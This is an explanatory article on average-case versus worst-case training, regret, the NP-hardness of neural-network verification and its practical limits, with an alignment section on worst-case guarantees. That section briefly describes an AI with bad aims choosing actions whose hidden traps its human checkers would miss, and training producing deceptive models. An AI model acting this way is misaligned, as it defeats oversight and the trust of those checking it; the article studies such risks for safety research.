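# Worst-case optimisation and average-case training: why the first is intractable for complex tasks, and when the second suffices

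## Average loss and worst-case loss

A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of choosing those numbers from data. A loss function measures how badly the model does. For each input and its correct answer, it returns a number that is zero for a perfect response and larger for worse ones. A model that sorts photographs or steers a car will meet millions of inputs, so an engineer has to decide how to combine the losses into one score.

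Engineers usually minimise a model's average loss by sampling inputs, computing the loss on each, and adjusting the parameters to lower the mean. The alternative is to score the model by its worst input alone. Both ideas are older than modern machine learning. As Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann recount in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Beale and Dantzig independently formulated the optimisation of expected loss in 1955, and Soyster proposed optimising against the worst member of a set in 1973. Soyster's version was attractive partly because a worst case over a simple set requires no integral, whereas computing an exact expectation over many uncertain quantities can take time exponential in their number. With neural networks, however, sampling gives a good estimate of the average with little computation, while the worst case is hard to compute.

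### The criteria, from mildest to strictest

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the correct answer and $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for the loss. An input distribution $P$ states how likely each pair $(x, y)$ is. The average loss, which statisticians call risk, is the expected loss over draws from $P$:

$$R_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

Nobody knows $P$ exactly, so average-case training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the mean over $n$ sampled examples instead:

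$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

A low average loss limits how common bad failures are, but not how bad they get. If losses range from 0 to 1 and average 0.001, inputs with the maximum loss have a total probability of at most 0.001. But total failure on one input in a million adds only a millionth to the average, so training to minimise the average creates almost no pressure to remove it.

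Robust loss is somewhat stricter. For each sampled input, imagine an opponent who may alter it within a small neighbourhood $B(x)$, such as all images that differ from $x$ by a barely visible amount in each pixel. Robust loss averages the damage this opponent can do:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell(\theta; x', y)\Big].$$

An adversarial example is an altered input that makes the model err. Robust loss takes the worst loss near each input and then averages over inputs, so a model can fail completely near a rare input and still have a low robust loss.

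Worst-group loss guards against a different danger. The engineer divides the inputs into a finite list of groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$ and scores the model on the group where it does worst, $\max_g R_{P_g}(\theta)$. At the strict end stands worst-case loss, the largest loss on any pair in a stated set $\mathcal{Z}$:

$$\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

A maximum is never smaller than an average of the same numbers. So if $\mathcal{Z}$ contains everything the other criteria cover, and $P$ is a mixture of the groups, average loss is the smallest of the four losses and worst-case loss is the largest. Robust loss and worst-group loss fall in between, and either can be the larger of the two, because a model can handle small changes to typical inputs well and whole classes of atypical inputs badly, or the reverse.

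Distributionally robust optimisation puts all of these on one scale. It minimises the largest average loss over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible input distributions:

$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} R_Q(\theta).$$

If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains a single distribution, the largest expected loss over $\mathcal{Q}$ is the average loss. If it contains every distribution on $\mathcal{Z}$, the result equals the worst-case loss, as Kuhn and colleagues note, since a distribution may place all its weight on the worst input. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture of the $m$ groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on one group, which gives the worst-group loss. For robust loss, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the distributions an opponent can make by moving each input within its neighbourhood.

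To see why the choice matters, suppose a delivery robot works in buildings of which 95% have an open floor plan and 5% have a blocked corridor that forces a detour. The loss in a building is the probability that the robot fails to arrive.

| Control program | Loss, open plan | Loss, blocked corridor | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.059 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.1025 | 0.15 |

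Program A's average loss is $0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.059$, a little over half of B's, but its worst-case loss is more than five times B's. If the share of blocked buildings is $q$, A's average loss is $0.02 + 0.78q$ and B's is $0.10 + 0.05q$, so A has the lower average only when $q$ is below about $0.11$. An engineer should install A if she is sure that the share will stay near 5%, and B if she thinks it could climb past 11% and wants protection if it does.

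The same swap occurs in real models. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men, the smallest of four groups, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. When training was stopped early, the classifier that minimised average loss reached 94.6% accuracy on average and 25.0% on its worst group. The one that minimised worst-group loss was less than three points lower on average, at 91.8%, but reached 88.3% on its worst group. With standard settings and full training, however, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. Models that large can fit every training example almost perfectly, which brings both average and worst-group loss close to their minimum on the training data, so neither criterion can distinguish between such models.

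Worst-group loss can also hide high losses on some examples, because it is still an average within each group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that two existing methods lost much of their worst-group accuracy on a set of coloured digits when the make-up of a group changed.

### When the worst case cannot rank models

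Worst-case loss is the strictest criterion, but it cannot distinguish between programs that are all certain to fail on the same input. If the robot's list included a building where someone had walled up the destination, programs A and B would both fail there. So would every other program, including one that never leaves the charging station, and all of them would have a worst-case loss of 1. An ambiguous input causes a similar problem. If the same blurred photograph is labelled "cat" in one record and "dog" in another, any definite answer is wrong about one of them.

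Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1995) describe this problem in forecasting in *How to Use Expert Advice*. Their forecaster announces a probability $p$ of rain each morning and loses $|p - y|$ in the evening, where $y$ is 1 if it rained and 0 if not. They assume nothing about the weather. For any forecast, one of the two outcomes gives a loss of at least 1/2, so a forecaster who says "50%" every day has the best possible worst-case loss. They call naive worst-case analysis "fruitless" for this reason.

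Saturation harms training as well as ranking. In reinforcement learning, a model, or policy, learns by trial and reward, and one way to make it robust is to have a second program design its training environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) points out that a designer trained only to lower the policy's reward will build mazes with unreachable goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with a simulated mouse that hunts for cheese. About 18% of the ordinary random mazes had no solution, compared with around 80% of the mazes kept by a reward-minimising designer under most training mixtures. Mice trained with this designer did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they seldom found any reward to learn from.

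Using regret instead of loss fixes this by subtracting the loss that no program could have avoided. Regret is how much worse a model does than a chosen comparison policy; on a single input, it is the model's loss minus the comparison policy's loss. In the walled-up building, the best achievable loss is 1, so every program has zero regret and the building no longer affects the ranking. If the comparison policy is whichever of A and B does better in each building, program A's largest regret is $0.80 - 0.15 = 0.65$ and B's is $0.10 - 0.02 = 0.08$, so B ranks above A.

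Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues likewise compared their forecaster with the best of a fixed panel of experts on the same sequence of weather, and proved that the gap can stay small for any sequence. Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent in the same mazes and rewarded the maze designer by the margin between the two agents, so an impossible maze brought no reward. They also proved that, under ideal optimisation, minimising the largest regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. The proof assumes that such a policy exists and that outcomes divide cleanly into successes and failures, with a gap between the two classes wider than the spread within either.

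Regret also helps when inputs are merely noisy. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a simple example. One distribution always yields 0.1, and the other yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its single estimate, under squared error.

| Estimate | Loss, constant | Loss, coin | Largest loss | Largest regret |
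|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest loss selects the estimate 0.6 over 0.3, even though 0.3 is a much better compromise between the true means of 0.1 and 0.5. This happens because the coin's unavoidable noise adds 0.25 to the loss of any estimate. Regret subtracts that noise, so minimising the largest regret selects 0.3.

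Even so, regret is not the right criterion everywhere. Agarwal and Zhang construct a second case with three models and two distributions. The first model has losses of 0 and 1, and the second has losses of 0.5 and 0.9. The third has a loss slightly above 0.5 on the first distribution and a loss of 0.4 on the second. Minimising the largest regret selects the second model, although its loss is only slightly lower than the third's on the first distribution and 0.5 higher on the second. This happens because regret on the first distribution is measured against the first model's loss of 0. That model does very badly on the second distribution, and no single model can match the benchmark on both.

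Regret can also saturate, as loss did, if the comparison policy has information the learner lacks. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with the goal hidden at one of two ends. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and choosing the wrong end gives −1. The ideal policy for each maze goes straight to the goal, but the learner cannot see where the goal is and can only guess, so its regret stays at 1. Ordinary mazes, where the learner could still improve, have regret of at most 0.9. A regret-maximising designer therefore settles on the T-mazes, and learning stops. To avoid this, the comparison has to be achievable by a single policy with the learner's own information. The paper's method instead keeps the fully informed comparison but works in rounds, fixing the policy's behaviour in the highest-regret mazes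 and then minimising the largest regret over the rest.

### Why alignment researchers care about the worst case

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a guarantee about average performance on the training distribution is not enough for a powerful system, because a catastrophic failure might quickly do irreversible damage. Such a system must never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs and even with small probability. Christiano considered the difficulty of guaranteeing this one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with ordinary machine learning might be impossible.

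Average loss lets a million good decisions offset one bad one. This is reasonable when somebody can repair the damage, but average loss is a poor measure if the bad decision is irreversible and prevents any further decisions.

Christiano, however, asked for less than perfection on every input. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues recount, he distinguished benign failures, in which a system handles a novel situation incompetently, from malign failures, in which it stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. A benign failure can still be disastrous if the stakes are high or an attacker exploits it, but Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out such failures in the worst case. He was more hopeful about ruling out malign ones. A robot that cannot deliver a parcel to the walled-up building can still refrain from knocking down the wall, so "never do deliberate harm" is at least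 the kind of requirement that a model could meet on every input.

The two kinds can be hard to distinguish. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slight error in the prediction is benign by itself, but a powerful search then optimises for the mistaken prediction.

Training on average reward can leave a model with the wrong goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed in a harmless setting where a mouse learns to find cheese in a maze. They usually placed the cheese in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" nearly always called for the same moves. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a mouse with the wrong goal can lose, on average, no more than the share of mazes in which the two goals call for different moves. If training stops within some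 tolerance of the best average reward, and that share is below the tolerance, training can end with the wrong goal in place. In the experiments, mice trained on average reward navigated competently to the empty corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Regret-based training produced the right behaviour when only 1% did, though it too failed when such mazes were rare enough or absent.

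*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Buck Shlegeris, 2021) distinguishes several arguments that people in alignment make in worst-case terms. One is that something is optimising against you. If an AI system with bad aims proposes actions and ten people check them for hidden traps, the system will look for actions whose traps the checkers would miss, so it does not help that such actions are very rare. Another argument is only that most of the possibilities are bad. Some researchers hold, for example, that training can arrive at a deceptive model by more routes than at a sincerely aligned one. This argument is about proportions, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts parameters step by step to lower the training loss, does not search for the most dangerous model that fits the data. If half the models it might find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be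 about half.

Shlegeris admits confusing these two arguments until days before writing the essay. They are easy to confuse because both concern the same training run. Once a misaligned model exists, blocking some of its strategies achieves little, since it can use the others. Before one exists, the risk depends on how common such models are among those that training might produce, so showing that one is possible does not show that training is likely to produce one.

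Most of the other reasons on Shlegeris's list concern where to put effort. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper on every line because a scheme that survives one also works without one. A researcher who thinks disaster unlikely may still work on the bad scenarios, where extra effort changes the odds most. A hundred improbable mishaps may each deserve attention. The last reason, that planners tend to be too optimistic, concerns what to expect. Shlegeris reports Mary Phuong's suggestion to divide the list into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to concentrate on the cases where they do. Only the first kind is evidence that a low average loss will not be enough in practice.

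Where they hold, an engineer may want a guarantee for every input, at least against malign failures. This requires finding the worst input, which for neural networks is in general NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The search also needs a definition of failure precise enough to test for, and "works towards an unintended goal" is too vague. Training a model that passes the test may also take far more data or computation than training one that does well on average. If the engineer gives up on guarantees and samples inputs instead, a million trials will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs on one input in a billion.

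## Why finding a model's worst input is computationally hard

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. A machine that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$ of them. Searching only near a known input still leaves too many possibilities to test. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if an opponent can raise each number by one step, lower it by one step or leave it unchanged, there are more than $10^{1{,}465}$ altered images.

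A search over many possible inputs can still be easy. If a model's loss were a weighted sum of those 3,072 numbers, an engineer could find the worst image in one pass by setting every number with a positive weight to its maximum and every number with a negative weight to its minimum. This method fails for a neural network because the worst setting of one number depends on the others. A fast method that worked for every network would also solve thousands of problems in logic, scheduling and design that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

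### A logic puzzle inside a network

The argument that finding a model's worst input is hard relies on a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each joining three literals. A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation, and a clause holds if at least one of its literals is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. A proposed assignment is quick to check, but $n$ variables have $2^n$ possible assignments. 3-SAT is NP-hard, which means that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can be efficiently translated into it.

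In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT into a question about neural networks, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier. They studied networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which forms a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin's *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the Reluplex paper established that robustness verification for such networks is NP-complete. This means that the problem is NP-hard and that a computer can quickly check any proposed counterexample.

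Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a translation simple enough to work by hand. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). A literal's value $\ell$ is $x$ for a plain variable and $1 - x$ for a negated one. Every clause gets four ReLUs. Three of them look at one literal each, and the fourth looks at the mean $L = (\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3)/3$. Together they give the clause a score:

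$$s_C = \tfrac{2}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\text{ReLU}\big(\ell_j - \tfrac12\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(L - \tfrac13\big).$$

The network's output is the sum of the scores of all $m$ clauses.

Take the clause "A or B or not C", with A true, B false and C false. The literal values are 1, 0 and 1, so the first three units output 1/2, 0 and 1/2, which the weight of 2/3 turns into a total of 2/3. The mean is 2/3, so the fourth unit outputs 1/3. The score is $2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3$. Only the number of true literals matters:

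| True literals | First three units, weighted | Fourth unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A false clause scores 0, and a true clause scores 1/3 no matter how many of its literals are true, because the fourth unit subtracts the surplus.

The network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, and a half-true variable might in principle earn more than any proper assignment. It never does. Let $\delta_j$ be the distance from $\ell_j$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Whether $\ell_j$ lies above or below 1/2, the term $\tfrac23\text{ReLU}(\ell_j - \tfrac12)$ equals $(\ell_j - \delta_j)/3$. With $D = \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3$, the score therefore simplifies to

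$$s_C = \min\big(L, \tfrac13\big) - \tfrac{D}{3}.$$

Now round every variable to 0 or 1. If the clause comes out true, its score becomes 1/3, and the formula shows that it was no higher before. If the clause comes out false, its score becomes 0. In that case all three literal values were at most 1/2, so each equalled its own $\delta_j$, the mean $L$ equalled $D/3$, and the old score was zero or less. Rounding never lowers any clause's score, so the network reaches its maximum at a proper assignment:

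$$\max_x g(x) = \frac{m - u^*}{3},$$

where $u^*$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. For example, three variables allow eight clauses with different patterns of negation, and every assignment breaks exactly one of the eight. The matching network has 32 ReLUs and a maximum of 7/3. Soltanalian also maximised 18 networks built from random formulas with a general-purpose optimiser, and the results agreed with the equation to about 14 decimal places.

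Suppose the output is a loss, and an engineer uses a verifier to check whether it stays at or below $(m-1)/3$ on every input. The loss exceeds this bound on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore give a fast method for solving 3-SAT and every problem that translates into it. Even small networks are enough for this argument, since a formula of 100 clauses gives a network with one hidden layer of 400 ReLUs.

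Estimating the worst-case loss of these networks to within 5% is also NP-hard. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. A satisfiable formula gives a network with a maximum of $m/3$, while a formula of the second kind gives one with a maximum of at most $0.9 \times m/3$. An estimate accurate to within 5% would therefore be enough to tell the two kinds of formula apart.

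Restricting the width of the network does not help much either. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that verification stays NP-complete when no layer is more than four neurons wide, as long as the network may be deep. They also studied a network that repeatedly receives its own output as input, as a controller acts on the situation its last action produced. Their construction stores the state of an arbitrary computer program in the digits of four numbers, and the network runs the program as it repeats. Deciding whether the network ever reaches a bad region is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which no algorithm can do correctly in every case. If the number of repetitions has a fixed limit, an algorithm can answer the question, but the computation required grows steeply with the limit.

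### Hard networks and typical networks

NP-hardness is itself a worst-case result. If P differs from NP, no verifier is fast on every network, but most networks could still be easy to verify. The hard ones may be rare exceptions, with weights set so precisely that even a tiny change would make them easy to verify.

Soltanalian examined that possibility using smoothed analysis. An adversary designs the network, random noise then shifts every weight a little, and the verifier only has to be fast on average over the noise. With noise of standard deviation $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) on weights between −1 and 1, there is still no exact verifier that runs in polynomial expected time for every network the adversary might design, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time.

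The two kinds of formula in Håstad's theorem can be told apart by whether the output stays below $19m/60$. The maximum output is $20m/60$ for a satisfiable formula and at most $18m/60$ for the other kind, so the noise must move the output by $m/60$, or about $0.017m$, to change the answer. Soltanalian's bound on the combined effect of all the shifted weights averages about $0.009m$. Both amounts grow in proportion to $m$, so the average bound stays below the required shift as the network grows, and the probability that the noise changes the answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$.

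This depends on the margin growing with $m$. In a network where a single clause determines the answer, the margin stays fixed while the noise accumulates. In simulations, Soltanalian measured the noise level at which the bound guaranteed the answer only half the time. Joining 128 copies of a small network hardly changed this level when every copy added to the margin, but lowered it by a factor of about 136 when only one copy did.

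The theorem still starts from a network that an adversary built. Soltanalian writes that it does not predict how long a verifier will take on networks trained from data. It also does not rule out fast methods when a network has a fixed small number of inputs, when few of its units can switch on or off, or when training has produced wide margins. The only reason for optimism it removes is the idea that generic weights are enough to make verification fast. The theorem also covers only the checking of a finished network. Cryptography is more useful for the separate question of whether a robust network is hard to learn.

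### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

If P differs from NP, an exact verifier cannot run in polynomial time, but its running time might still be far below $2^n$. For sharper estimates, researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$. Through translations like the one above, the hypothesis implies that for some networks, exact verification takes time exponential in the network's size.

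The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with an algorithm whose core an internal Claude model had found without human input. Both come with computer-checked proofs. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), the new algorithms count a formula's satisfying assignments in time

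$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but only slightly more slowly.

The proof that verification is NP-hard does not depend on the hypothesis, so it still rules out polynomial-time verifiers unless P equals NP, which remains an open question. The lower bounds that claimed fully exponential time are no longer supported.

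Brunner and colleagues propose to rebuild them on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt (1990). It states that for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas of length $L$ in time $O(2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}})$. The new algorithms do not contradict this, since their exponent eventually exceeds $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ however small $\varepsilon$ is. Brunner and colleagues also prove that most translations from 3-SAT carry the weaker bound over to other problems. Soltanalian's networks grow in proportion to the formula, so under the Satisfiability Hypothesis no algorithm could verify every network of size $s$ in time $2^{s^{0.99}}$, for example. This is close to the bound that the better-known hypothesis gave before it was refuted after 27 years, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproven.

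The new algorithms also do not help anyone who has a network to check. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, computed that the faster of OpenAI's two versions is just exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, found that Anthropic's method, after several improvements, overtakes the best existing ones at about $2^{420}$ (or $10^{126}$) clauses for formulas with as many clauses as variables. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that the crossover comes at $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables. Tuning will not make the method practical for general 3-SAT, because Majdoddin also shows that a broad class of algorithms, including Anthropic's, cannot provide a gain there below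 about $2^{6000}$ variables.

### What verifiers can do in practice

A practical verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case loss. To get the lower bound, it searches for bad inputs, usually by starting from one input and repeatedly changing it in the direction that raises the loss. Adversarial training repeatedly runs the same kind of approximate search. The worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss on any input the search finds, but a failed search does not prove that there are no bad inputs. The upper bound is a value that the loss cannot exceed on any input in the set. If it is low enough, the network is safe on the whole set.

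The standard way to compute an upper bound is bound propagation. In its simplest form, the verifier starts with an interval for each input and calculates an interval for each unit, layer by layer. To find the highest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the top of each interval where the weight is positive and the bottom where the weight is negative. This takes little compute, and the true value always lies inside the calculated interval, but that interval can be much too wide.

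Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Each output lies between −2 and 2. If the next layer computes $z = y_1 + y_2$, interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4. But $z$ equals $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. The interval is twice as wide as it should be because interval arithmetic treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as independent, when in fact they cannot both equal 2.

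Such errors compound with depth. In an experiment on networks 256 units wide, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the intermediate bounds in a more precise method with plain intervals. The final bounds hardly changed in a two-layer network, but they changed by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

The more precise method, CROWN, keeps each bound as a linear function of the original inputs, so it would get $z = 2x_1$ right. It loses precision at the bend in the ReLU. If a unit's input can range from −1 to 1, CROWN bounds the ReLU with one straight line above and another below. At an input of 0, the upper line is at 1/2, while the ReLU's true output is 0. Newer versions adjust the slope of the lower line to tighten the result, but some slack usually remains, and then the verifier can only return "unknown".

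Branch and bound removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier picks a unit whose input might be positive or negative and treats each possibility separately. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. The verifier discards any case that the new bounds prove safe and splits the others again. Given enough time, this settles every question about a ReLU network, but $k$ undecided units can produce up to $2^k$ cases. NP-hardness suggests that no general method will avoid this kind of growth on every network, though good bounds can eliminate most cases before they are split further.

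How far this gets depends on the network, and an annual competition called VNN-COMP keeps score. The organisers give each tool a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or produce an input that breaks it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools on networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods just described on graphics processors. Its results on four sets of questions show where the difficulty lies:

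| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) patterns of units switched on and off. Even so, three of the seven tools settled every question within the 116-second limit. The number of inputs seems to matter more than the number of parameters. The image generators include far larger networks than the classifiers do, but only five input numbers vary, each within a small range.

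On the image classifiers, α,β-CROWN proved 100 properties, disproved 29 and left 71 undecided. These figures understate its ability on ordinary images, because the benchmark's creators had removed the properties that a basic version of CROWN could prove. Even a perfect score would give only a limited guarantee, since most properties in the competition cover a small neighbourhood of one input or a limited part of the input space. Proving the property around each of a thousand test images bounds the robust loss on those images, but not the worst-case loss over all images. The safety certificates are the exception, since their properties must hold for every state of the system, but those systems have at most six dimensions.

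*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limits in networks trained to be provably robust. One contributor trained six such image classifiers and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of them. For the worst of the six classifiers, it could not decide for 14.33% of the test images whether changing each colour value by at most 2/255 could alter the answer.

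Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder still to verify. The contributors of the competition's transformer benchmark deliberately made its two networks shallow and narrow, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger. Memory becomes an obstacle well before that size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer connecting 4,096 inputs to 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds.

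Verifiers can also be wrong. One set of questions in the competition consists of 3-SAT formulas translated into networks. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the answers are known in advance, so the verifiers' results can be checked. In 2025 the organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples against three of the seven tools. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that broke a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, because the two machines rounded the same calculation differently. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network when it runs on a real machine.

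### When nobody can write down the property

All of this assumes that the engineer can state what counts as a failure. In the competition, a property is a set of inequalities, such as "the score for this class stays above the scores for all other classes". No comparable formula identifies harmful advice or a deceptive answer, so a verifier could not check for them even with unlimited computing power.

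The safeNLP benchmark shows how the difficulty arises even in a simple case. It is designed to guarantee that a classifier recognises when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. The benchmark takes rewordings of each question, uses a language model to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and draws the smallest box containing the results. A verifier then checks that a small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. This proves the network correct for every point in the box, but other ways of asking the same question may fall outside it, and most points inside it may match no sentence. People guessed that the box could stand in for every way of asking the question, and no verifier can check that guess.

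In Christiano's 2018 discussion of worst-case guarantees, specifying malign behaviour seemed at first sight more like an unfixable problem than the amount of computation needed. He assumed an overseer, a person or system that judges the model's behaviour, that was considerably smarter than the model in training. Such an overseer might recognise a malign output when it saw one, even if nobody could define malign outputs in advance.

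His first proposal was to train a second model to predict the overseer's verdicts and use that model as the specification. Because the second model would not need to run in the finished product, it could be far slower and more thorough than the model it evaluated. Verification would then transfer the slow model's reliability to the fast one. The image generators in the competition are a small example of this. One network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula defines "a picture of a car 20 metres away", so a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier proves that the estimate stays close to the request.

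In the miniature, the proof establishes only that the judge approves of every picture, and the judge may approve of some because it misreads them. Christiano acknowledged that his proposal moves the problem to the model of the overseer. He hoped to build that model in stages, starting from a simple process that people already trust and combining many copies of it into a stronger overseer. Each stage would use verification to produce a trusted model for the next. The first stage would still need its own guarantee, perhaps obtained by covering only a narrow range of questions.

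Christiano's other idea was to do without a written specification and make the adversary's search easier. If the adversary may choose only real inputs, a proof that it will fail amounts to a list of all the inputs, which is impossibly long. If it may also choose from a larger set of imaginary attacks, its search can become simple enough to complete, and the proof becomes short. Bound propagation already works this way. In the example with $y_1$ and $y_2$, interval arithmetic in effect lets the adversary set both to 2, although no real input does. If the network is safe against this stronger adversary, it is safe against every real input. Christiano suggested giving the adversary similar freedom against a program that recognises catastrophes, which would replace the written specification.

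The program would also have to evaluate the imaginary attacks, which is difficult. An imaginary case such as "both sums equal 2" is harmless when the property is an inequality, because an inequality applies to any numbers. It is much less clear how an overseer should judge a conversation whose parts could not occur together. Christiano noted that such a proof would have a subtle statistical meaning and no longer be an ordinary certificate.

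The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that verification methods generally assume they can consult the specification quickly and as often as they like, whereas consulting an overseer takes considerable time and effort. He expected a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries than training the model does, with the ratio getting worse as the environment became more complex. Somebody would also have to extrapolate from a limited number of the overseer's verdicts to every possible input.

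Christiano replied that if evaluating the specification takes somewhat more compute than running the model, verification should take only somewhat more compute too. Shah granted that his objection had probably assumed a very fast model. Christiano also doubted that the number of queries must always be so large. If the property is easy to satisfy by a wide margin, and the task takes nearly all of the model's capacity, verification might add little to the compute needed for training. The competition results offer some support, since α,β-CROWN settled about 95% of the questions about classifiers that had been trained for provable robustness. But those questions concerned tiny changes to small images, and their specification was an inequality that takes almost no compute to evaluate.

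## Why learning a robust model can cost more computation and data

Even if an engineer could instantly find any model's worst input, they might still fail to train a robust model. A robust model may not exist. If one does, the training data may not be enough to distinguish it from the many other models that fit the data equally well. Even with enough data, every practical algorithm may take too long to find it.

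Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed these as possible reasons why every image classifier of the time could be fooled by adversarial examples, and added that perhaps nobody had yet found the right algorithm. They called a model robust if it had a low robust loss.

Bubeck and colleagues doubted that robust classifiers for images don't exist, because people recognise pictures despite small changes. Other researchers had proved that no classifier can be robust if a sufficiently smooth function generates the images from random noise. Bubeck and colleagues replied that the function behind real images may not be smooth enough for that proof to rule out robustness to small changes. If a robust classifier does exist, the remaining explanations for the difficulty are the computation and data needed to learn it.

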